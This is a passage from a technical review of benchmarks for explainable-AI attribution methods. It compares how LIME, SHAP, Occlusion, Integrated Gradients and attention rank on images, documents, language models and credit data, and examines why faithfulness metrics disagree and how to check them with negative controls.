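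Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranks consistently high on faithfulness and robustness, but on point clouds it falls near the middle of the 14 explainers, with a mean rank of 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness. LIME, the least faithful explainer on images, has the best mean rank for faithfulness on point clouds, 5.2, and the worst for robustness, 13.2. Klein and colleagues link this improvement in faithfulness to the lower dimension of point clouds. On images and scans, LIME and kernel SHAP also depend strongly on how the input is divided into patches, which is slow to tune. Klein and colleagues chose the explainers' settings by eye. They later found that other reasonable settings gave similar rankings, but they checked only the top five explainers. Better patches might have helped LIME and kernel SHAP.

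The metrics often disagreed about the same explainer, partly because they remove information from the input in different ways. Klein and colleagues tested whether each explainer's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. The ranks of Occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other explainers did so in only about 27% of cases, while those of kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP did so in a large majority. Kernel SHAP's low ranks are therefore among the more dependable results in the benchmark. Attention methods received the most contradictory ranks. On images, an attention method combined with LRP ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

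The three complexity metrics agreed with one another, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they measure what people mean by a simple explanation. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so a compact blob of 500 pixels over a dog's head counts as more complex than 100 specks scattered over the picture, although most people would find the blob easier to read.

### Documents two years later

LATEC covers only computer vision as it stood in 2024. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) audits explainers for models that process business documents such as forms and receipts. The model with the most types of input uses the words, their order, their position on the page and the page image. The audit applies 17 metrics to 13 explainers, using four models and eight datasets, across three tasks: classifying a document, labelling its words and answering questions about it.

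Some explainers assign a number to every pixel and others to whole regions, which would make complexity scores hard to compare. Saifullah and colleagues therefore add up all attributions within each word or image patch before scoring them. They rank the explainers for each pairing of dataset and model and average the ranks. Many of the differences are not statistically significant.

Occlusion was the most faithful explainer, followed by raw attention, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients. Expected Gradients did not reach the top four, and DeepLIFT, which did respectably on images in LATEC, scored among the lowest on most metrics. Attention methods were clearly the most robust, and LIME was among the best on complexity. Kernel SHAP satisfied the rule that attributions add up to the prediction, but did considerably worse on everything else. It used 200 samples to estimate attributions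 for possibly hundreds or thousands of features, so these results are weak evidence about exact Shapley values.

Occlusion and feature ablation may rank high partly because most of the faithfulness metrics replace features with the same neutral content that these methods use. This overlap also helped feature ablation on tabular data. Raw attention doesn't replace features, so its high rank is harder to attribute to the metrics.

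Two metrics were useless in this setting. Monotonicity checks whether the output changes steadily in one direction as features are added in order of importance. It nearly always returned 0 because a single small reversal fails the test. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the same problem on tabular data, where every explainer it scored failed. Infidelity, which adds noise to the input, gave nearly identical scores to almost all the explainers in DocXEval. Rankings based on either metric would therefore mostly reflect random variation.

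The three best explainers overall were Occlusion, raw attention and Integrated Gradients, but they often explained the same model differently. On one collection of scanned documents, raw attention placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, whereas Integrated Gradients placed most of them in the text. Someone who wanted to know whether the classifier relies on a page's text or its layout would get opposite answers from these two explainers.

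Saifullah and colleagues suggest relying on Occlusion in such cases because of its faithfulness scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a more cautious procedure, which counts a difference between two explainers as a real disagreement only after checking that both address the same output at the same level of detail, treat missing features the same way, and are free of sampling error. Raw attention fails the first check because attention weights show how a network mixes its inputs and don't measure an effect on any particular output.

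### Language models

Audits of language models have so far been narrower. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) compares LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and attention on film reviews and tweets, using five BERT-type models, which classify text rather than generate it. Its four metrics are agreement with human reasoning, robustness, consistency, and contrastivity, which is how far explanations of different classes differ. To measure agreement with human reasoning, three machine-learning experts annotated 100 texts from each dataset, and LIME's attributions matched their annotations best.

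None of the four metrics compares the explanation directly with the model's behaviour. LIME's result is therefore about plausibility, which seems to be a poor substitute for faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) tests two attribution methods on seven large language models and reports no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness. In a third of the configurations, the explanations were less faithful than random ones. A ranking alone would not show this, because some explainer comes first even if all of them are worse than random.

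*Noiser* (2025) reports faithfulness scores for ten explainers on six text-generating models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The averages below are for a task called LongRA, and higher is better.

| Explainer | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Noiser | 5.07 |
| Occlusion | 3.01 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.25 |
| SHAP | 1.95 |
| LIME | 0.48 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.47 |

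Noiser, the method that the paper proposes, ranks first, so the order of the others is more informative. Occlusion does well, as in DocXEval, but attention is at the bottom. The published scores probably contain an error, because the scores for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B are identical to four decimal places for eight of the ten explainers. Leaving out both models changes the averages, but Noiser is still first, Occlusion second, and LIME and the attention methods last.

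People who use a language model to answer questions from documents often want to know which passage an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares methods for identifying that passage on models that include Llama 3 8B, and finds none consistently best. One of its metrics removes the k highest-rated passages and measures how much support the answer loses. On one set of questions, the method TracLLM scores 14 at k = 1, compared with 34 for ContextCite, but at k = 5 they tie for first place with 54. TracLLM apparently finds the right passages but ranks them in the wrong order, which is a problem for a reader who checks only one source.

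### How to summarise a suite

A suite with 20 metrics produces more numbers than most people will read, and the way they are summarized can change the result. In LATEC's robustness ranks on images, for example, the mean and the median put two methods in opposite orders. Integrated Gradients came first on two of the six metrics and between 11th and 13th on the other four. Its mean rank is 8.3, better than the 10.5 of Score-CAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's late layers. But its median rank is 11.5, worse than Score-CAM's 9.5, because the two first places improve its mean much more than its median.

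Near-duplicate metrics also give one idea extra weight in the mean rank. Three of the six robustness metrics are variants of relative stability and rank the explainers almost identically. Expected Gradients came first on all three and 9th, 7th and 6th on the other three. If the three variants count as one metric, its mean rank worsens from 4.2 to 5.75, and it still leads but by a smaller margin.

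The choice of which other explainers to include can also change which of two explainers ranks higher. Suppose explainer A beats explainer B on two metrics and loses on the third. If the audit includes only these two, A has the better mean rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If it also includes two explainers that do worse than both on the first two metrics but land between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1. B then has the better mean rank, 1.67 against 2.00, even though both explainers' scores are the same as before.

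The weights given to different properties have the largest effect. The next table combines LATEC's image ranks for three explainers in three defensible ways. The lowest value is best.

| Weighting | Expected Gradients | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT SHAP | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each property counts equally | 9.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 | DeepLIFT |
| Each of the 20 metrics counts equally | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 | DeepLIFT SHAP |
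| Faithfulness and robustness count equally, complexity not at all | 4.9 | 8.4 | 6.2 | Expected Gradients |

Two of these schemes could be called unweighted. The second gives faithfulness 55% of the weight only because 11 of the 20 metrics measure it. Klein and colleagues' doubts about the complexity metrics might lead someone to choose the third.

A profile keeps a separate score for each property, which avoids choosing weights but still rules out some explainers. On images, DeepLIFT has better mean ranks than LIME and kernel SHAP on all three properties, so neither of them could rank first under any set of positive weights. DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients are each best on one property, so the choice among them depends on what the explanation is for.

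### The Trust Score

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a single number instead. Their Trust Score is

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1,

where R is robustness to small random changes in the input, F is fidelity, and both weights are one half by default. They tested it on 253 records of food security in Madagascar, each with 83 features, using LIME and SHAP on three classifiers. To compute F, they replace the k most important features with their averages and take

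Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|,

averaged over several values of k.

This formula gives higher scores to explainers that choose features the model ignores. If removing the top features lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.1, Fₖ is 0.11, and if the prediction stays at 0.9, Fₖ is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues read the score the opposite way, writing that a fidelity near 1 means the prediction shifts noticeably when the top features are removed. On the neural network, LIME has F₃ = 0.984, which they take as a sign that its top three features are important, but removing them changed the prediction by 1.6% on average. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%.

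Using 1 − F in place of F corrects the direction, and the published figures are enough to recalculate the scores.

| Classifier | SHAP, published | LIME, published | SHAP, corrected | LIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.799 | 0.640 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

After the correction, SHAP also leads on the neural network, where the published score favours LIME. XGBoost with SHAP moves from third place among the six pairs to first, but partly because SHAP gave some inputs empty explanations, with an attribution of zero for every feature. These zeros broke the robustness formula, so Ralinirina and colleagues add a tiny constant to each attribution. They say their framework detects uninformative explanations, but the empty ones came to light because the formula failed, and with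 the constant added, two empty explanations count as identical and get a perfect robustness of 1.

For XGBoost, fidelity was about 0.62 whether three features or 82 were removed. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model. Fidelity would also stay flat if the model relied on only two or three features and both explainers had found them, because removing more features would have no further effect.

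Sign errors of this kind also occur in separate scores. Naretto and colleagues measure stability by how much an explanation changes relative to a change in the input, but then treat high values as stable, which reverses their stability ranking on tabular data. A reader who has the separate scores can at least check each one against its formula, whereas a combined score can look plausible even when one of its metrics is inverted.

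### Which weaknesses recur?

LIME was unstable in most of these audits. In LATEC, it ranked at or near the bottom for robustness on images and point clouds. Naretto and colleagues found that small changes to ImageNet photographs altered LIME's explanations more than those of any of the ten other explainers. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports that LIME and SHAP were much less robust than DeepLIFT when explaining the same neural network on tabular data.

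Random sampling is the likely cause, as in the earlier tabular comparisons. In the Madagascar data, SHAP's robustness was at least 0.90 on the two tree-based classifiers, where TreeSHAP needs no sampling, and 0.69 on the neural network, where kernel SHAP relies on it. Text is a partial exception, since the audit of BERT-type models found LIME more stable than Integrated Gradients and LRP. Short texts such as tweets have few words to remove, so the same number of samples covers a larger share of the possible word combinations.

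Attention methods are stable in both LATEC and DocXEval, but their faithfulness varies between audits, with good results on documents and poor ones in *Noiser*. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also finds that pure attention performs poorly and SHAP performs well on text classification, and attributes this partly to its choice of metrics.

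Other weaknesses appear only with certain kinds of model or data. LRP does worse on transformers, where its usual rules no longer preserve the total being divided among the neurons. Heatmaps from a network's late layers are less faithful on medical scans than on other images, probably because the network represents scans more coarsely. For language models, the task may matter as much as the architecture. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compared explainers on Llama 3.1 8B. Several did well when the answer depended on one short passage, but all except the proposed method did much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

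Rankings are more consistent within one kind of data. Klein and colleagues found only small differences between datasets, and also between networks, except for LRP and the late-layer heatmaps. An auditor can therefore reasonably reuse a ranking from similar data and a similar model. But LIME ranked last on images and first on point clouds, so a ranking can be badly misleading when applied to a different kind of data.

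## Why do faithfulness metrics rank the same explanations differently?

Faithfulness metrics often rate the same explainer differently, as they did in the LATEC benchmark. One main reason is that they may measure different relations between an explanation and the black box, in which case each can be right. The other is that they may run the black box on altered inputs so unlike its training data that the output reveals little about the original prediction.

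### Three metrics, three winners

Most faithfulness metrics alter the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation would lead one to expect. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric called infidelity:

average of [ Σ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]².

Here I lists the amounts subtracted from the features, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The sum is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower scores are better.

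DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two metrics for text. The explanation here is a rationale R, a selection of words that supposedly led to the prediction:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

In both formulas, f is the probability of the class the model predicts from the full text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower that probability. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because a sufficient rationale keeps the probability up on its own. Both metrics can also score attributions, with the k features with the highest attributions as R. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and don't favour either metric.

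*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which these three metrics contradict one another. The black box has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations, with infidelity computed on the four inputs that have exactly one feature off.

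| Explanation | Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A is best on infidelity and worst on the other two metrics. B does better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. So any two of the metrics rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

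The metrics disagree because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, like the two dog patches in the earlier example. Removing either one lowers the model's output by at most 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19. Infidelity removes only one feature at a time here, so A gets a perfect score by giving both features small attributions. Comprehensiveness removes both at once when it scores C.

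The different rankings don't come from measurement error or an erratic black box, since every metric score is exact and switching on a feature never lowers the black box's score. There is also a reason not to dismiss either of the text metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that they did better than the others when *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tested how often metrics prefer real explanations to random ones.

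### Three choices behind a metric

Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which black-box response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They express eight published metrics in this form.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | The drop matches the one the attributions predict | Average |
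| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large drop | None (one input) |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top features replaced, more at each step | Large drops | Average |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to the top features | Large changes in either direction | Average |
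| Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale removed | Small drop | None (one input) |
| Insertion | Blurred picture with the top pixels restored, more at each step | High output | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to all but the top features | Small changes in either direction | Average |

The table helps locate where metrics disagree. For example, if removing a feature raises the output, this lowers the comprehensiveness score of an explanation that named the feature, while the prediction gap on important features treats rises and falls the same. REVEL's local fidelity can be analysed the same way. Its altered inputs each have one grey patch, the favourable response is a small error of g, and the results are averaged.

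Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. The metrics may reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, make one shared but incomplete idea precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the second source best explains the differences among the eight metrics. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be checked for accuracy. But a highlighted sentence could mean that the prediction depends on that sentence, or that the sentence alone is enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second.

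The counterexample is good evidence that measurement error cannot explain all of the disagreement. The case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker, because the eight metrics Shanklin and colleagues considered all judge an explanation by the black box's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to metrics of this kind.

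### Picking the altered inputs can pick the winner

Of the three choices, the altered inputs have the best-understood effect on rankings. In the counterexample, switching off two features at a time, using the four pairs whose scores appear above, changes infidelity to 89 for A, 113 for B and 107 for C. C now ranks above B, although the formula and the explanations have not changed.

Yeh and colleagues proved a more general result. For several choices of altered inputs, they identified the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity.

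| Altered inputs | Best possible explanation |
|---|---|
| One feature changed by a tiny amount | The gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features set to zero, weighted by SHAP's kernel | Shapley values |
| All features moved to a baseline at once | Any whose attributions add up to the total change, as with Integrated Gradients |

(In every case except the gradient's, one first multiplies each coefficient by the change in its feature, to turn slopes into contributions.) If an auditor computes infidelity by blanking out one feature at a time, then no explainer can therefore beat Occlusion. This overlap between metric and method probably helped Occlusion on business documents and feature ablation on tabular data.

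Deletion tests, which remove features in order of importance and record how fast the output falls, favour some explainers. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show this with linear models. For f = 5x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2, the gradient ranks x₁ first because its slope is 5, against 1 for x₂. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 0.5, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. The gradient would therefore do badly in a deletion test even though it describes the model's slopes exactly. Wang and Wang conclude that one should not use a metric to score explainers that have a different goal.

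### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained network may respond less predictably to altered inputs than the black box has so far. Removing most of the words from a film review leaves a fragment unlike any review in the training data, and the model's output may change more because the text is unusual than because evidence is missing. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this the main drawback of common faithfulness tests.

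The usual deletion score for images is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as more and more of the pixels the explainer ranks as most important are removed. A small area is supposed to mean that the explainer found the pixels that matter. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) argues that once enough pixels are removed, the picture no longer resembles the training data and the model's probability for it is unreliable. The paper proposes correcting the score with an estimate of how typical each altered picture is.

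Wang and Wang found that this effect can overturn a ranking. They ran deletion tests on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, an image network. Early in the test, masking random pixels lowered the score of the correct class faster than masking the pixels rated highest by Grad-CAM, an explainer that makes coarse heatmaps. The explainers that did best tended to pick out isolated pixels, as random masking does, whereas Grad-CAM picks out whole regions.

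To separate the effect of the masked pixels' location from that of their scatter, Wang and Wang masked random pixels chosen only from the 15,000 to 30,000 that Grad-CAM rated highest, out of about 50,000 in the picture. This lowered the score faster than either masking random pixels across the whole picture or following Grad-CAM's own order. Both location and scatter therefore matter. Yeh and colleagues had pointed out that removing scattered pixels loses very little information, because the neighbouring pixels remain. If so, much of the drop in score under scattered masks must come from how unusual the masked picture is. An auditor can at least make this effect equal for all explainers by adding up attributions within fixed patches and removing whole patches.

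Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network, so we can't be sure how much of a disagreement is due to odd behaviour. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours in a picture and predicts the most common one, so we know which pixels matter. It can also include channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count at random. Masking a pixel with a new colour then has an unpredictable effect, as it might in a trained network.

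Zhang and colleagues conclude from simulations of this kind that the usual tests, which alter the input and measure the change in output, are unreliable measures of faithfulness. The disturbance depends on which pixels a metric masks, so this alone could make two metrics disagree. The strength of the effect in real networks is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues designed the disturbance themselves.

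One remedy is to train a new model for each number of masked pixels, so that masked pictures are no longer unfamiliar to the model. ROAR, which Wang and Wang describe as a modification of the deletion test, does this. But the retrained models may rely on different features than the original model, which is the one being explained.

### How far away is "local"?

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, measured how much several faithfulness metrics alter a picture when testing an explanation. They used 50 photographs and a ResNet50 network. They calculated the distance between the original and altered pictures as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, which range from 0 to 255.

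Two of their metrics turn the explanation into a linear function and measure its error on copies very close to the original picture, much as local fidelity does. The others are the deletion test, which they stopped after half the pixels had turned black, and three metrics that darken each pixel according to its importance. The table also includes two distances for REVEL's 8 by 8 grid, calculated by assuming that greying a patch changes its colour values by about 60.

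| Altered picture | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Copies in the two neighbourhood metrics | 233 to 306 |
| One grey patch (REVEL's local fidelity) | About 2,900 |
| Half the patches grey | About 16,500 |
| Half the pixels black (deletion) | 30,000 to 43,000 |
| Unimportant pixels darkened | 27,000 to 52,000 |

A distance of 306, spread evenly over the picture, would change each colour value by about 0.7, too little to see. A typical deletion distance of 39,000 would change each by about 88. These metrics are all supposed to test an explanation of one prediction, but some test it over a hundred times farther from the original picture than others. REVEL's local fidelity falls in between, at about ten times the distance of the neighbourhood metrics. An explanation could therefore be accurate for invisible changes but fail when one patch turns grey, and it could look over-focused in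 one audit but not in another.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also compared how the metrics ranked seven explainers. The two neighbourhood metrics gave identical rankings, but their rank correlation with deletion was only 0.43. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the best deletion score. But when the small changes were chosen to lower the network's output, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients had errors of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for SmoothGrad.

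On average, the four distant metrics correlate at 0.73 with one another and at 0.59 with the neighbourhood metrics. This is only weak evidence that distance matters. With seven explainers, a difference of this size could easily be chance, and three of the four distant metrics use the same altered picture, which could also explain why they agree.

Distance in colour values only roughly indicates how strange an altered picture is. Brightening every value by 10 gives a distance of about 4,400 on these pictures, although the photograph looks almost the same. Changes aimed at lowering the output, however, raised the average error of plain gradients from nearly 0 to 0.11 within a distance of 233. An auditor who calls a metric local should therefore report how far the altered inputs are from the original and what kind of change produced them.

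### Reasons for refusing credit

If metrics disagree because they measure different things, the purpose of an explanation might determine which metric to use. Shanklin and colleagues examine a case where law defines much of that purpose. US lenders who refuse credit must notify the applicant of the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their records.

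Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It then divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors and gives those with the largest shares as the reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as one faithfulness metric does. Each altered input replaces a set of the applicant's factors, drawn according to SHAP's kernel, with the reference values. A response counts in a notice's favour if risk falls more when the set contains more of the factors the notice names, and a correlation combines the results.

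They argue that the setting justifies a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant, who needs to know what fell short of the standard. One example method in the guidance uses averages for applicants at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a much more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Legal support for a reference near the threshold is only partial, because the guidance also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants.

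The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each of the two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

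Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, calculated on the same example, disagree about which notice is best.

| Factors in the notice | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries (the Shapley choice) | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments and credit use | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The law does not mention comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is more relevant to an applicant who wants to reduce the predicted risk as much as possible by correcting two factors. Sufficiency better suits someone checking how much of the risk the stated reasons can account for by themselves.

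Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve the problem either. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would assign no effect to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects.

### Choose by use, or stop claiming faithfulness?

When metrics disagree, Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the one that fits the explanation's use and justifying each of the three choices behind it. This works well when the use is as specific as a credit notice, though even then it leaves an important choice open. Image benchmarks rarely specify a use. A company might also pick whichever defensible metric favours its explainer, so an auditor should fix the metric before seeing the scores.

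Wang and Wang, who are more sceptical, advise researchers not to claim that explanations of deep networks are faithful until someone works out how to measure faithfulness, and to show instead that explanations help with practical tasks such as debugging. Earlier tests by Tomsett and colleagues support some of this doubt. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they found that the explainer ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another, and that some metrics depended strongly on settings their creators had not documented.

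Opposite rankings alone are not a reason to give up on faithfulness, since the four-feature example produces them even with exact scores. Dependence on arbitrary settings is more damaging, because no use of the explanation would favour one setting over another. An auditor can test for this dependence by filling the removed patches with grey, then blur, then average colours, and changing nothing else. If the ranking changes, the metric probably reflects the network's reaction to the filling. In the credit case, however, changing the reference profile also changes the comparison that the applicant reads about, so a different ranking would not necessarily indicate an error.

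## How can one tell whether a metric detects a bad explanation?

A metric that gives the same ranking whatever fills the removed patches can still give good scores to bad explanations. The simplest check is a negative control, an explanation that the auditor has deliberately made worthless. A sound metric must score it badly. The Quantus guidelines advise users to include a random explanation for this reason. The check works even if nobody knows the correct explanation, because enough random damage will make almost any explanation worse.

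### Damaging explanations by known amounts

Selbæk and Hammer ran a graded version of this test on the feature curves that they had built from SHAP, LIME, PDP and ALE explanations. Each curve gives a feature's contribution to the prediction at every value of the feature. They damaged the curves in two ways:

- Noise: they added a random number to each point on a curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own, so features with large and small effects suffered comparable damage.
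- Permutation: they shuffled a curve's values among its points. A curve that rises steadily from −2 to 2 keeps all its values, but no longer shows which feature values raise the prediction.

They left the data unchanged, because adding noise to it would also change the correct explanation. For each combination of dataset, black box, data split and explainer, they then checked whether six metrics scored the intact explanation above the damaged one.

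Faithfulness correlation and infidelity compare attributions with changes in the black box's output, and Selbæk and Hammer's own R² compares rebuilt predictions with real ones. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions under small changes to the input. Sparseness (the Gini index of the attributions) and complexity (their entropy) measure how concentrated importance is in a few features. The table gives the share of comparisons each metric got right; guessing would score 0.5.

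| Metric | Mean | Permuted | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| R² of rebuilt predictions | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| Infidelity | 0.738 | 0.347 | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Sparseness | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 |
| Complexity | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 |

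The gap between faithfulness correlation and R² is not statistically significant (p = 0.371), and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their metric is better than the best existing one.

Infidelity mostly detected noise but usually rated permuted curves better than intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling preserves the size of the attributions, and that infidelity largely tests size when the input changes are small. Another reason may be that these curves contain contributions, whereas Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient has the best infidelity for tiny changes. If f = 3x and x averages zero, the slope is 3 everywhere, but the contribution 3x runs from negative to positive. Unless contributions are first converted into slopes, the intact curve is already a poor match, and shuffling makes it little worse.

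This would explain a score near 0.5, but not one of 0.347. The rest could come from interpolating between the points of a curve. After shuffling, neighbouring points have unrelated values that partly cancel when interpolated, so the attributions become smaller on average. A metric that penalises large attributions would then give the shuffled curve a better score.

### Why noise can improve a complexity score

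Sparseness and complexity did worse than guessing at every level of damage. Selbæk and Hammer's explanation is that noise inflates some features' attributions by chance, which concentrates the total in those features. For example, if four features each have an attribution of 1 and noise adds 1.5, −0.8, 0.3 and −1, the attributions become 2.5, 0.2, 1.3 and 0.

| Explanation | Attributions | Entropy (low is good) | Gini index (high is good) |
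|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| With noise | 2.5, 0.2, 1.3, 0 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Both scores improve, although the noise has nothing to do with the black box.

Permutation adds no noise, so noise can't explain the low scores in that column, but correlation between features might. If two features tend to take extreme values in the same rows, their attributions might be 2 and 2 in an extreme row and 0.5 and 0.5 in an ordinary one. Shuffling one of the curves could change these to 2 and 0.5 in one row and 0.5 and 2 in the other, so the attributions in both rows become more concentrated on one feature.

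Selbæk and Hammer accept that complexity metrics were never supposed to measure faithfulness, so failing this test doesn't make entropy a bad measure of how much a person has to take in. A fairer negative control would split each feature into two identical copies that share its attribution, and check that the score gets worse. But many suites report complexity next to faithfulness as if a better score on either meant a better explanation, so an explainer could rise in the ranking because its attributions are noisy. It is also uncertain whether entropy captures complexity. Quantus' guidelines use it as their example of a metric that may not measure what its creators say it does.

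### Damage the test leaves out

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test is related to some of the metrics, because it damages curves and several metrics use attributions derived from those curves. Damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might produce a different ranking. Their own metric was almost guaranteed to score highly against noise, because it measures the squared error of predictions rebuilt from the curves, and independent noise in the curves always raises the expected squared error.

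The kind of damage used in the test helped max-sensitivity. Both noise and shuffling make a smooth curve jagged, so the attributions change more when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity scored about 0.96 whether the noise was mild or severe, which suggests that it was responding to jaggedness and not to the amount of error. Turning every curve upside down would make the explanation badly wrong but just as smooth, and max-sensitivity, sparseness and complexity would not change. A more demanding test would include these inverted curves.

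Even the mildest noise in the test badly damages an explanation. For an additive black box with independent features, noise of half a curve's standard deviation lowers R² by roughly 0.2 (by calculation), about twice SHAP's lead over PDP on the real datasets. A metric could therefore pass this test and still be unable to distinguish two reasonably good explainers.

How far a metric falls is also a poor guide to an explainer's quality. Permuting the curves lowered SHAP's R² from 0.798 to −0.416 and LIME's from 0.540 to −0.218. LIME's R² fell less because its curves are flatter, so permuting them does less harm.

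### Do the scores agree from picture to picture?

Another approach borrows from psychological testing, where the true value of a trait is also unknown. Psychologists distinguish validity (whether a test measures the right thing) from reliability (whether its results are consistent). A metric must be reliable to be valid, but it can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated each picture as a judge that ranks the explainers. They measured the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha,

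α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 if every picture produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The black box was a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the metrics were deletion tests and the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48. For the single-pixel correlation it was between 0.04 and 0.18.

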